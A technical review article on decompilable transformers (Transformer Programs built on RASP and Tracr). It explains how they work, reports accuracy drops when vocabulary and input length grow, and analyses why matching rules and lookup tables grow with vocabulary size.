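# Obstacles to scaling decompilable transformers beyond small vocabularies and synthetic tasks

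## What a decompilable transformer is and how small the existing ones are

A decompilable transformer is a neural network that can be converted exactly into a readable computer program after training. Its designers ensure this by restricting the network during training so that every state it can end up in corresponds to some program. They want a model that people can inspect, debug and check like any other code, which is far from possible with the large transformers behind today's language models. The first decompilable transformer appeared in 2023. All the published ones are small, and they either solve toy puzzles or label short pieces of text.

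### What the parts of a transformer do

A transformer turns each token in its input (a word, part of a word or single character) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. The lists are called the residual stream, and they work as the network's memory because later layers can read what earlier layers wrote.

Most layers have two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. A layer usually has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values back to that position. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and computes something new from the information collected there.

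An ordinary transformer does all of this with long lists of real numbers that have no fixed meaning. Two heads may write into the same part of the residual stream, and one head may read a little from every position, so it is hard to trace what one component passed to another.

### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes the same machinery as a small programming language called RASP. Its *select* operation compares keys and queries at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet some condition. *Aggregate* then combines the values at the marked positions. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations compute on each position alone, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, a RASP program can count how often each letter of "hello" occurs by marking every pair of positions that hold the same letter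 and counting the marks for each position, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each program variable a separate slot in the residual stream, and the feed-forward layers act as lookup tables when their inputs are categories. One compiled program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x". Its residual stream holds 14 numbers per position: 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables it computes. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) similarly compiles programs written in another language, PSL, into a transformer.

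A compiler starts from a program that somebody has already written. Recovering a program from a network that learned its task from data is harder, because an arbitrary transformer has no obvious counterpart in RASP.

### How Transformer Programs constrain the network

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this problem by training only networks that have a counterpart in code. They called both the networks and the resulting code Transformer Programs.

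The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a set of separate named variables. Most are categorical, which means that each takes one of a fixed number of unordered values, called its cardinality, *k*. The network stores such a variable as *k* digits, with a one at the current value and zeros elsewhere. The input has two variables, the token and its position. Each head writes its result into a new slot, so nothing is overwritten. A model with *L* layers of *H* such heads and nothing else ends up with 2 + *L* × *H* variables at each position, or (2 + *L* × *H*) × *k* digits.

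A head may read only three of these variables, one each as its query, key and value (it can use the same variable twice). Its matching rule, which the papers call a predicate matrix, is a *k*-by-*k* table of zeros and ones with a row for every query value and a column for every key value. Each row contains a single one, so each query value matches exactly one key value. Friedman and colleagues also tried rules with several ones per row in preliminary experiments. Those models did about as well, but their programs were harder to understand.

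The matching rule can fit several positions or none, but the design uses hard attention, in which each position reads from exactly one position. If several match, the head takes the nearest, and if none match, it takes the first position, which holds a start marker. Copying from a single position keeps the output categorical, whereas averaging "a" and "b" would not produce a letter.

A feed-forward module reads two variables and writes one new categorical variable. The module still contains a small neural network, but two categorical inputs with *k* values each have only *k*² possible combinations, so the conversion procedure can run the module on all of them and record the results in a lookup table. For example, Friedman and colleagues trained a program to check strings with two types of bracket. First, a head copies the previous bracket, and a module then looks up the pair formed by the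 previous and current brackets. For the two illegal pairs, "(}" and "{)", the table returns 13, an arbitrary label. A head in the second layer searches for a 13 and passes that information to later positions.

Numerical attention and factored embeddings extend these basic components. Numerical attention adds up numbers from all matching positions, which lets a program count. For text, factored embeddings represent each word by several categorical variables, each with few possible values. A final classifier adds up every variable's contribution to the score of each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The classifier's weights stay real numbers, so an extracted program consists of discrete code plus a table of scores.

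### A worked example

The simplest Transformer Program in the 2023 paper has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward modules. Its inputs are strings of alternating letters and numbers that end with a letter. The correct answer is the number that followed the final letter earlier in the string, or "unknown" if that letter has not appeared before. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1.

The vocabulary has four letters and four numbers. A start marker and a padding marker bring this to ten token values, and the sequences are up to ten positions long, so *k* = 10. With the start marker at position 0, the example looks like this:

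| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head uses the position variable as both query and key, and the token as value. Its matching rule pairs position 1 with position 0, 2 with 1, 3 with 2 and so on. This writes the previous token next to each token, producing the bottom row of the table.

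The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key, and it matches each letter with the same letter. At position 7 the token is "a", so the head attends to position 2, the only earlier position where the first head wrote "a". It copies the token there, a 1, and the classifier returns 1. Interpretability researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, and it also occurs in ordinary language models. When a letter is new, nothing matches, so the head attends to the start marker, which leads to the answer "unknown".

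The learned program was right on every example in a held-out test set. Anyone reading its code can see that, at position 9, the first head oddly copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because position 9 always holds the last letter of a full-length string, and the second head needs only what the first head wrote next to the numbers.

### From blended choices to code

Even here the two heads have about 2 × 10²² possible combinations of settings, since each head chooses three variables and fills in ten rows of a matching rule with ten options per row. That is too many to try, so training starts with a soft model, in which every choice is a weighted blend of the options that gradient descent can adjust. Training then anneals the model by gradually lowering a temperature (from 3.0 to 0.01 in this case) until each blend is nearly a single choice. Fixing each choice at its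 most likely option gives the hard model, which a deterministic procedure converts into a Python program, called the extracted program.

Each matching rule becomes a function made of if-statements, with one branch for all the query values that share a key value. Friedman and colleagues describe the resulting program as functionally identical to the network, and they could step through it with a standard debugger. The program is identical only to the hard model. The soft model can give different answers, so *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) evaluates the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately.

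Instead of restricting the network during training, one can translate an ordinary transformer afterwards. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-style models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They proved that an exact translation into a RASP-like language exists, provided that linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps. But the translation grows exponentially with the size of the model. For a model with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string, it was 16,201,616 lines long. Pruning cut this to three lines, but the pruned program is no longer guaranteed to match the model exactly. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful when the short program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs.

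Other groups have kept the restrictions and changed the design. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) aimed to improve performance without giving up interpretability. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categorical variables with ordinary numbers. Its conversion is looser, because it searches for a formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs of each feed-forward module. The fit is often extremely close, but it lacks the guarantee that a complete lookup table gives.

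### The sizes so far

Friedman and colleagues tested their design on seven algorithmic tasks. Five of them (reversing a string, sorting it, ranking its symbols by frequency and two counting tasks) used a vocabulary of 8 and inputs of at most 8 tokens. The two bracket-checking tasks used inputs of up to 16 tokens. They also tested the first five with both vocabulary and length raised to 16. Their text tasks were tagging names in news sentences and classifying questions, film reviews and other short texts. For these, they kept the 10,000 most common words, replaced the rest with a single "unknown" token, and removed inputs longer than a limit of 32 or 64 words. The table gives these sizes alongside those of Lee and colleagues, who trained Transformer Programs on the seven algorithmic tasks and two forms of addition.

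| Source and task | Vocabulary | Longest input | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, letter-number strings | 4 letters, 4 numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Same, five algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 (1 for one counting task) | 4 or 8 |
| Same, bracket checking | 2 or 4 brackets | 16 | 3 | 4 or 8 |
| Same, name tagging | 10,000 words | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| Same, text classification | 10,000 words | 64 | 1 to 3 | 4 or 8 |
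| Lee and colleagues, nine algorithmic tasks | 5 or 6 values, 10 digits, or 2 or 4 brackets | 6 to 16, by task | 1 to 4 (6 in one test) | 2 to 16 (24 for some addition models) |

For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and accepts up to 1,024 tokens of input. It also generates text, which none of the models in the table do.

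Related designs are no larger. Zhang and colleagues call their models "relatively small". The models that Huang and colleagues decompiled had one, two or four layers, although some handled inputs of up to 150 tokens.

Even small models can produce long programs. After automatic pruning, the best programs for the seven tasks in the 2023 paper ranged from 160 lines for the simpler counting task to 892 for one of the bracket tasks. Lee and colleagues inspected two programs for ranking symbols by frequency, and each had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, not counting the classifier's table of scores.

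A lack of computing power probably didn't keep these models small. Friedman and colleagues trained each of their algorithmic models in five to fifteen minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Lee and colleagues estimate that their main set of 2,160 training runs took 260 to 415 GPU hours in total, which is very little by current standards.

### Three requirements for a correct program

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish three conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on a learned program. The first is expressivity, which means that the architecture can represent a correct program for the task. Researchers usually show this by writing a reference program by hand. A reference program proves that a solution exists for a given range of inputs, but it may not be the smallest solution, and it is not evidence that training would find it.

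The second requirement is trainability. Training has to find a correct program and then keep its accuracy as the blended choices narrow to single ones. The gap between the two requirements is already visible at length 8. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for sorting and reversing that need two layers and one head, while the best learned programs for the same tasks use three layers with eight heads in each. The learned programs scored above 99%, but training did not find anything close to the compact solution.

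The third requirement is verifiability, meaning that someone can establish that the program is correct on every input in a stated range. High test scores aren't enough to establish this. Lee and colleagues found a counting program that got every sampled test sequence right but failed on another input with a permitted length and permitted symbols.

Each obstacle to larger models affects one of these requirements. Tables that grow with the vocabulary and poor support for quantities limit what a program of manageable size can express, and tasks on real text may have no compact program at all. Annealing losses and badly chosen matching rules are failures of training. The work of checking grows quickly with the length of the input, and components that stay opaque reduce how much of the model anyone can check.

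## How accuracy falls with larger vocabularies and longer inputs

Transformer Programs solve most small puzzles almost perfectly, but on several of them accuracy drops sharply when the vocabulary and the input length grow from 8 to just 16. Standard transformers lose much less accuracy. The usual scoring also makes the programs look better than they are, because it gives credit for partly right answers.

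### From 8 symbols to 16

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on reversal, sorting, frequency ranking and the two counting tasks, histogram and double histogram. In histogram, the program labels each symbol with the number of times it occurs, so "abbc" becomes 1221. In double histogram, it labels each symbol with the number of different symbols that occur equally often, so "abbc" becomes 2112, because "a" and "c" both occur once and only "b" occurs twice.

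Each task came in three sizes: a vocabulary of 8 with inputs of up to 8 tokens, the same vocabulary with up to 16 tokens, and a vocabulary of 16 with up to 16 tokens. These numbers include the special markers for start, end and padding, so a vocabulary of 8 leaves five or six ordinary symbols. For every size, Friedman and colleagues generated 20,000 examples and set aside a fifth for validation and testing. They tried several combinations of layers and heads, trained each five times from different random starting weights, and reported the test score of the model that did best in validation. They measured token accuracy, the share of output symbols that are correct.

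*Reproduction Blog*, a student project by Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, repeated the test with the published code. It kept the numbers of layers, heads and feed-forward modules that had worked best at the smallest size, rather than searching for the best model at each size.

| Task | Study | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
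|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Friedman and colleagues | 99.8% | 64.7% | 48.2% |
| | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.7% | 62.8% | 42.1% |
| Sorting | Friedman and colleagues | 99.8% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| | Sochirca and colleagues | 100.0% | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| Frequency ranking | Friedman and colleagues | 75.7% | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| | Sochirca and colleagues | 82.1% | 74.8% | 53.8% |
| Histogram | Friedman and colleagues | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
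| | Sochirca and colleagues | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Double histogram | Friedman and colleagues | 98.4% | 83.3% | 97.4% |
| | Sochirca and colleagues | 64.1% | 81.7% | 71.3% |

Accuracy falls most on reversal, where it drops as soon as the strings get longer. On frequency ranking, it is low from the start but collapses only when the vocabulary grows as well. It barely changes on histogram. On double histogram, it rises and falls with no clear relation to size, which suggests that luck in training affects accuracy on this task more than size does.

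The first set of figures comes from an earlier version of the 2023 paper. In the final version, Friedman and colleagues added standard transformers with the same choice of two or three layers and four or eight heads. Their accuracy also fell as the tasks grew, but they beat the Transformer Programs on every task except the two histogram tasks. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the programs do well on those because numerical attention gives them a built-in way to count.

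In the hardest setting, the accuracy gap between the standard and decompilable transformers reached more than 50 percentage points. The decompilable transformer scored below 50% there only on reversal and frequency ranking, so the gap must have occurred on one of these two tasks, and the standard transformer must have got more than 98% of the symbols right on that task.

More training data recovers some of the lost accuracy. When Sochirca and colleagues raised the number of examples from 5,000 to 100,000, accuracy on reversal with the small vocabulary and long strings rose from 41% to 78%. With the larger vocabulary, reversal accuracy peaked at 55%. Accuracy on frequency ranking changed by only about two points at either of the larger sizes.

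### Strings longer than any in training

Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues tested longer inputs in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. They trained models on strings of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens and tested them on strings up to ten tokens longer than any in training. For the two bracket tasks, every training string had the same length and the test strings were twice as long. They used the model sizes from the 2023 paper and averaged the results of five runs.

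On most tasks, programs did better on unfamiliar lengths when they had been trained on a wider range of lengths. Histogram programs did about as well on the longer strings as on the training strings. Reversal programs stopped fitting even their training examples as the maximum length grew. Sochirca and colleagues also found that training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the programs are not just memorising their training data and then failing on new strings.

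The difference between histogram and reversal probably arises because reversal depends on position. A histogram program can count matches by comparing symbols, wherever they appear. To reverse a string, a program has to pair each position with another, and its matching rules need a separate row for every position. A row for a position that never occurs in training gets no training signal.

### Whether Adaptive Transformer Programs do better

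Lai-Dang and colleagues changed the attention heads and how training narrows blended choices to single ones, then repeated the scaling test on reversal, sorting and frequency ranking. Their reversal programs scored 99.99%, 83.11% and 59.35% at the three sizes, beating the original design by 18 points on long strings and by 11 points when the vocabulary also grew. Their sorting programs scored 87.6% at the largest size.

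It is unclear how much of this improvement is real, because the baseline scores differ between papers. For double histogram at the smallest size, Lai-Dang and colleagues give the original design a score of 66.78%, while Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40%. The adaptive version scored 91.81%, which is 25 points above the first baseline but almost 7 points below the second.

Other reruns are just as far apart. Oosterlaar and colleagues got 99.67% with the model size from the 2023 paper, while Sochirca and colleagues got 64.11%. Random starting weights could explain most of this difference. Lee and colleagues trained double histogram programs from five different starting points, and the share of strings labelled entirely correctly ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%. A study that reports the best of several runs will therefore show much higher accuracy than one that reports a typical run. The amount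 of training data may also have contributed, since Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 examples per task and Friedman and colleagues used 16,000.

The two papers also report different results for standard transformers on sorting. Friedman and colleagues found that standard transformers outperform Transformer Programs, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues report that adaptive programs consistently outperform standard transformers. At the largest size, both can be right only if a standard transformer scores between 81.8% and 87.6%. Sochirca and colleagues reached 88.1% at that size with the original design, so the changes made in adaptive programs may not improve sorting accuracy.

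Lee and colleagues' own implementation of the adaptive design averaged 65.0% token accuracy over five runs on frequency ranking with short inputs, compared with 81.8% for the original. Their implementation may not have matched the published version in every detail, but the result is a reason for caution. The gain on reversal has better support, since two separate tests of the original design agree fairly closely on that task. The adaptive programs still get about four in ten symbols wrong at the largest size.

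### How token accuracy flatters the programs

When a model sorts a list, one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong, but token accuracy can still be high. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured sequence accuracy, the share of answers that are entirely correct.

Lee and colleagues trained models with one to four layers, 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and 2, 4 or 8 feed-forward modules per layer. They trained each of these 48 configurations from five random starts on each of nine tasks, for a total of 2,160 models. The two addition tasks came from Oosterlaar and colleagues. Both involve adding numbers of one or two digits, and one includes letters as hints to mark each digit's place. Inputs were 16 tokens long for the bracket tasks, and the other inputs were about as short as in the smallest setting above. The table shows the best model that Lee and colleagues selected for each task,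 not the average.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | none |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | none |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 0.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 1.3 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 3.6 |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 1.0 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 66.4 |
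| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 72.4 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 51.9 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for the first six tasks, but for the last three it changes whether a program seems usable. One addition program has 75% token accuracy but gets fewer than 3 sums in 100 right.

Part of the reason is that an answer is right only if every symbol in it is right. If a program gets each symbol right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a whole seven-symbol answer right only about 70% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, though. In double histogram, they cluster in a few strings, which keeps per-symbol and whole-answer accuracy close together.

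Filler symbols can also inflate accuracy scores for frequency ranking and addition. The answers are usually shorter than the inputs, so filler takes up the remaining positions, and the scoring code that Lee and colleagues inherited counts correct filler as correct output. For example, the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 should produce the ranking 4, 3, 1, followed by four fillers. One of the trained programs answered 4, 4, 1 with the correct filler, so it scored six out of seven, or 86%, for a wrong ranking. When two two-digit numbers have a two-digit sum, three of the five scored positions are filler, so a program could get both digits wrong and still score 60%. In the version of addition with hints, the letters in the answer follow a fixed order, which makes them easy to get right too.

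Even these low sequence accuracies come from selected models. Three of the five addition runs with different starting weights got no complete answers right. For frequency ranking, sequence accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 19.1% across runs. The selected model's 16.45% is not the highest, apparently because Lee and colleagues chose it by token accuracy. Their addition scores are also not comparable with those of Oosterlaar and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues first fixed two faults in the code that generated the sums. The code had turned each whole answer into a single token and limited the second number to one digit.

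Friedman and colleagues did not report sequence accuracy for the larger sizes, but it is probably very low for reversal. A full-length string in that task has 14 ordinary symbols. If errors were independent, a program with 48.2% token accuracy would reverse such a string correctly about once in 27,000 attempts. The true rate would be higher if errors cluster, and short strings are easier, but a program this inaccurate has clearly not learned to reverse strings.

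### Why the scaling tests do not identify a cause

Friedman and colleagues set the cardinality *k* to the vocabulary size or the maximum length, whichever is larger. Raising the maximum length from 8 to 16 therefore doubles *k* even if the vocabulary stays at 8, and every matching rule grows from 64 cells to 256. Raising the vocabulary size to 16 as well leaves *k* unchanged, yet accuracy falls by another 16 points on reversal and 25 on frequency ranking. Larger tables may explain some of the accuracy lost with longer strings, but they cannot explain this second drop.

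The training data also covers far less of the task in larger settings. Lee and colleagues count only 19,530 possible inputs for sorting at the smallest size, so 20,000 examples are enough to include nearly all of them. If the largest setting reserves the same three markers, it has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and the same number of examples covers almost none of them. A program that relies on a collection of special cases could do well in the small setting and fail in the large one. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, however, because standard transformers performed much better on the same range of inputs.

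Reversal and frequency ranking may well fail for different reasons. A short program can reverse strings of any length, and Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training for not finding it. Frequency ranking produces errors even on short inputs, and adding layers and heads helps little. The much wider search by Oosterlaar and colleagues raised its token accuracy only to 83.14%. The task may need operations that the architecture supports poorly, or training may be failing to find a good program here too.

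Training a model with *k* = 16 on the smallest version of each task would separate these causes. The inputs would be no harder than before, so any loss of accuracy would come from the larger tables alone. None of the scaling tests included such a run.

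## How tables and matching rules grow with the vocabulary

A matching rule has one entry for each pair of symbols, so a rule for 8 symbols has 64 entries, and one for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, has 2.5 billion. None of the scaling tests isolated the effect of larger tables on accuracy. Friedman and colleagues kept their text models small by representing each word as several variables, each with few possible values. This works for tagging and classifying text, but no single attention head can then check whether two words are the same.

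### The size of each part

A matching rule has *k*² entries, so doubling *k* makes it four times as large.

A lookup table that reads *l* variables has *k* to the power of *l* rows, so each extra variable multiplies the number of rows by *k*. Friedman and colleagues set *l* to 2 in all their experiments.

With attention heads only, the residual stream holds (2 + *L* × *H*) × *k* numbers at each position. A feed-forward module would add another *k*.

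The table works these formulas out for five cardinalities. The last column assumes three layers of eight categorical heads.

| *k* | Entries in a matching rule, or rows in a two-input lookup table | Rows in a three-input lookup table | Numbers per position in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 208 |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 416 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 832 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 260,000 |
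| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 125 trillion | 1.3 million |

A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, like the smallest GPT-2, would need 7.3 million numbers per position at the largest cardinality, whereas GPT-2 uses 768.

A large matching rule is mainly a problem during training, when each of the *k* entries in each of its *k* rows is an adjustable number. A single head with *k* = 50,000 has 2.5 billion of these entries, compared with about 124 million parameters in the whole of the smallest GPT-2. At four bytes each, the entries take up 10 gigabytes. Gradients and the two running averages kept by Adam, the optimiser that Friedman and colleagues used, bring this to about 40 gigabytes. After training, only the chosen key in each row matters, so the rule can be stored as a list of 50,000 pairs in about 100 kilobytes, although nobody could read through hundreds of such lists.

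Lookup tables cause trouble later, during conversion. The number of weights in a feed-forward module grows only in proportion to *k*, but conversion requires running the module on every combination of inputs. A modern graphics card could run a tiny network 2.5 billion times, but the resulting table would have 2.5 billion rows for one module. The table can't be reduced to *k* pairs, as a matching rule can, because every row can have a different output.

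The residual stream is wide because each value is stored as a one-hot vector, which hard attention does not require. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation* (2025) proves that a single hard-attention head can pick one value out of a list of function values, given its index, using a fixed-width vector at each position. However long the list is, only the precision of the vector's entries has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length. Transformer Programs use the wider format because it lets a matching rule pair any value with any other and lets a half-trained head hold a blend of all *k* values.

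### Why more flexible matching rules cost more

A row with a single 1 records a choice among *k* keys, which takes log₂ *k* bits, or 3 bits for 8 keys and about 16 bits for 50,000. Such rules are short, but they make some useful comparisons difficult, such as "less than", in which a query with the value 5 attends to every key below 5. Several RASP programs for sorting depend on this comparison.

If a row may contain any number of ones, a head can express "less than" directly. Each of the *k* entries can then be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so a row takes *k* bits.

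RASP can also be extended with score-based attention, which scores every query-key pair. The head reads the matching position with the highest score. A bracket-checking program, for example, can find the most recent opening bracket at the current nesting depth by using position as the score. Friedman and colleagues left score-based attention out of their design because it would make programs longer and more complex. Each query value would need an ordering of all *k* keys, whereas the existing rule needs only one key.

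There are *k*! possible orderings of *k* keys (40,320 for *k* = 8), so specifying one takes about log₂(*k*!) bits. This count is derived from Friedman and colleagues' description and assumes that no two keys have equal scores.

| *k* | Bits per query value, one key | Bits per query value, any set of keys | Bits per query value, ranking of all keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
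| 32 | 5 | 32 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 10,000 | 118,000 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 50,000 | 708,000 |

A ranking takes about five times as much information as a single key when *k* = 8, and about 45,000 times as much when *k* = 50,000. A head has *k* query values, so one score-based head could contain up to 4.4 gigabytes of information when *k* = 50,000.

These are worst cases. A ranking such as "the most recent position" fits on one line. But nothing in training favors learned rankings with short formulas, so a reader would generally have to look at the whole list.

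Score-based heads are also harder to follow on a single input. An ordinary head reads from the nearest match, but with scores, the reader also has to know that no other matching position scored higher.

Lai-Dang and colleagues added score-based attention to their adaptive programs. Their heads compute both an ordinary pattern and a score-based one, and a small network sets the weight of each, giving more to the scores when the ordinary pattern differs strongly from a learned reference pattern. They acknowledge that score-based attention increases program complexity, but their programs were shorter than the original design's on all eight tasks they compared. For frequency ranking, the length fell from 1,334 lines to 894. All of these tasks were small, with inputs of at most 16 tokens, so the line counts are weak evidence of how much code ranking 10,000 words would take.

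### A lookup table for frequency ranking

Some programs need tables that grow much faster than *k*². One example is frequency ranking, in which ties go to the symbol that appeared first. Lee and colleagues' reference program does this in two layers, each with *V* categorical heads and *V* numerical heads for *V* ordinary symbols. These heads count each symbol and find where it first occurs.

A matching rule can test whether two values are equal, but it can't directly test whether one position comes before another. The reference program therefore uses a lookup table for the ranking. The table takes all the counts, all the first positions and the number of the answer slot, and returns the symbol that belongs in that slot. Lee and colleagues estimate that the table's size grows roughly as *N* to the power of *V*, where *N* is the length of the input.

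The table gives this estimate for the three sizes in the scaling tests, assuming that two vocabulary entries are always special markers, as they are at the smallest size.

| Vocabulary and maximum length | *N* | *V* | Approximate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 6 | 262,000 |
| 8 and 16 | 16 | 6 | 17 million |
| 16 and 16 | 16 | 14 | 72 quadrillion (7.2 × 10¹⁶) |

At the smallest size, there are only 335,922 possible inputs. By this rough count, the lookup table is almost as long as a list of every input with its answer.

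The accuracy of learned programs follows a similar pattern, collapsing only when the vocabulary grew. But the learned programs can't be using this table, because with six symbols it takes 13 variables as input (six counts, six positions and the answer slot), while Friedman and colleagues' modules take two. The reference program therefore shows that the architecture can rank symbols by frequency if its modules take many more inputs, but not that the models in the scaling tests could have done so.

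Lee and colleagues do not claim that their program is the smallest possible, and a rough sketch suggests it could be much smaller. A program could compare the symbols two at a time, which makes 91 pairs for 14 symbols. For each pair, one two-input table could compare the counts and another the first positions. Each table would have around 16² = 256 rows, for a total of about 47,000 rows across all the pairs. Further small tables could then combine these results, add up how many symbols rank ahead of each one, and check that total against the answer slot. Replacing the one enormous table this way would take hundreds of modules and several more layers.

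Huang and colleagues found that programs extracted from ordinary transformers can also differ this much for the same task. They trained models to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. One extracted program used a variable with a separate slot for every possible sequence of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 would require 125 trillion slots. Another program copied the strings using only attention operations, without such a variable.

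The number of heads can also depend on the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues' reference program for sorting has three layers, each with one numerical head per symbol, so a version for 10,000 symbols would have 10,000 heads in each layer. Their programs for histogram and reversal need only one head per layer for any vocabulary, because a single matching rule either works for every symbol or doesn't depend on the symbols.

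### Splitting words into several variables

For text, Friedman and colleagues used factored embeddings. Their best name-tagging model represented each word by four variables with 32 values each. These variables can form 32⁴ = 1,048,576 different codes, more than enough to give each of 10,000 words its own. That would also be enough for GPT-2's vocabulary.

With *k* = 32, each matching rule has 1,024 entries, compared with 100 million if the word were a single variable. Two-input lookup tables shrink by the same factor. The residual stream now holds *m* word variables instead of one, so its width is (*m* + 1 + *L* × *H*) × *k*. For the name tagger's two layers of eight heads, the inputs and heads take up 672 numbers per position, compared with 180,000 for a single word variable. Only the list of codes still grows with the vocabulary, with 40,000 entries for 10,000 words, but this growth is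 linear and far easier to manage.

Training sets the codes, starting from GloVe vectors, a published set of word representations. A reader can then interpret each variable by looking at the words that share a value. In the name tagger, one value of one variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", among others. A second value covers "at", "In" and "Saturday", and a third mixes "German" with "television" and "newspaper". A value covers about 312 words on average, so a reader can't expect every group to have a clear meaning.

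The program can still use these groups. One head copies this variable from the previous word, and if the value is the one that includes "at" and "In", the current word is more likely to be labeled a location. Factoring kept enough information for the tagger to score 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

It does not solve the same problem for positions. The position is still one variable, which needs a separate value for every place in the input. In both kinds of text task, the cardinality equaled the maximum length, which was 32 for name tagging and 64 for classification. With GPT-2's 1,024 positions, a single position variable would bring each matching rule back up to about a million entries, unless the design factored positions as well.

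### What a single head can no longer do

The drawback of factored embeddings is that no single variable in the model can identify every word. This follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on how well training goes. When 10,000 words share 32 values, at least one value must cover 313 words or more. The same is true of any categorical variable that a later layer computes from the words, because it also has only 32 values.

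A head compares one query variable with one key variable. If it matches on an equal value, it may attend to any of the hundreds of words that share that value. It can't match all four variables at once, so it can't test whether two words are identical.

Using four heads, one for each variable, doesn't fix this because each head chooses its own position. Suppose words have only two variables and the program is searching for an earlier copy of the word with code (3, 5). If the earlier words are (3, 8) and (1, 5), the first head finds a 3 and the second finds a 5, although (3, 5) never appeared. The heads could copy the positions they found, and a lookup table could check whether these agree. That would catch the false match, but it would also miss some real ones. Each head takes the nearest match, so the first head can select a nearby word with the right first value instead of an exact copy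 further away.

The second head of the simplest Transformer Program performs this kind of search, which is possible because each letter is a single variable with ten values. If each word were encoded as four variables, the same head would check only one of them.

Copying has a similar limit. A head writes one variable with 32 values, which carries at most 5 bits, but telling 10,000 words apart takes more than 13 bits. Copying a complete four-part code therefore takes four heads that all read from the same position.

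If the position to check is known in advance, matching takes relatively few heads and lookup tables. Four heads can copy the previous word, four tables can compare its parts with those of the current word, and three more tables can combine the results. But to search the whole input this way, the program would have to copy every word to every position, which takes 128 heads for a 32-word input and 4,096 for a 1,024-token input.

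Designers can choose fewer, larger variables instead. For 50,000 words, the table shows the smallest cardinality that gives every word its own code.

| Variables per word | Smallest *k* | Entries in a matching rule | Average number of words per value | Heads needed to copy a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 224 | 50,176 | 223 | 2 |
| 3 | 37 | 1,369 | 1,351 | 3 |
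| 4 | 15 | 225 | 3,333 | 4 |

Representing each word with just two variables instead of one makes the matching rule about 50,000 times smaller, but one head can then no longer recognise a word exactly.

How much this matters depends on the task. A model can often rely on groups of similar words to tag names or decide whether a film review is positive, but a model that writes text has to repeat names and numbers exactly.

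### Shortening tables without changing their answers

Most rows of a large table would never come up in practice. The name-tagging data has 14,041 training sentences of at most 32 words, so it contains at most 449,312 word positions. If a module read both the current and previous words as whole words, the training data would use less than half a percent of the module's 100 million rows. The network inside the module would still produce an output for every other row, without having been trained on it.

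A conversion procedure could leave out the rows that the data never uses. The program would be much shorter, but it would no longer be guaranteed to match the network on new text, which will contain unfamiliar pairs of words.

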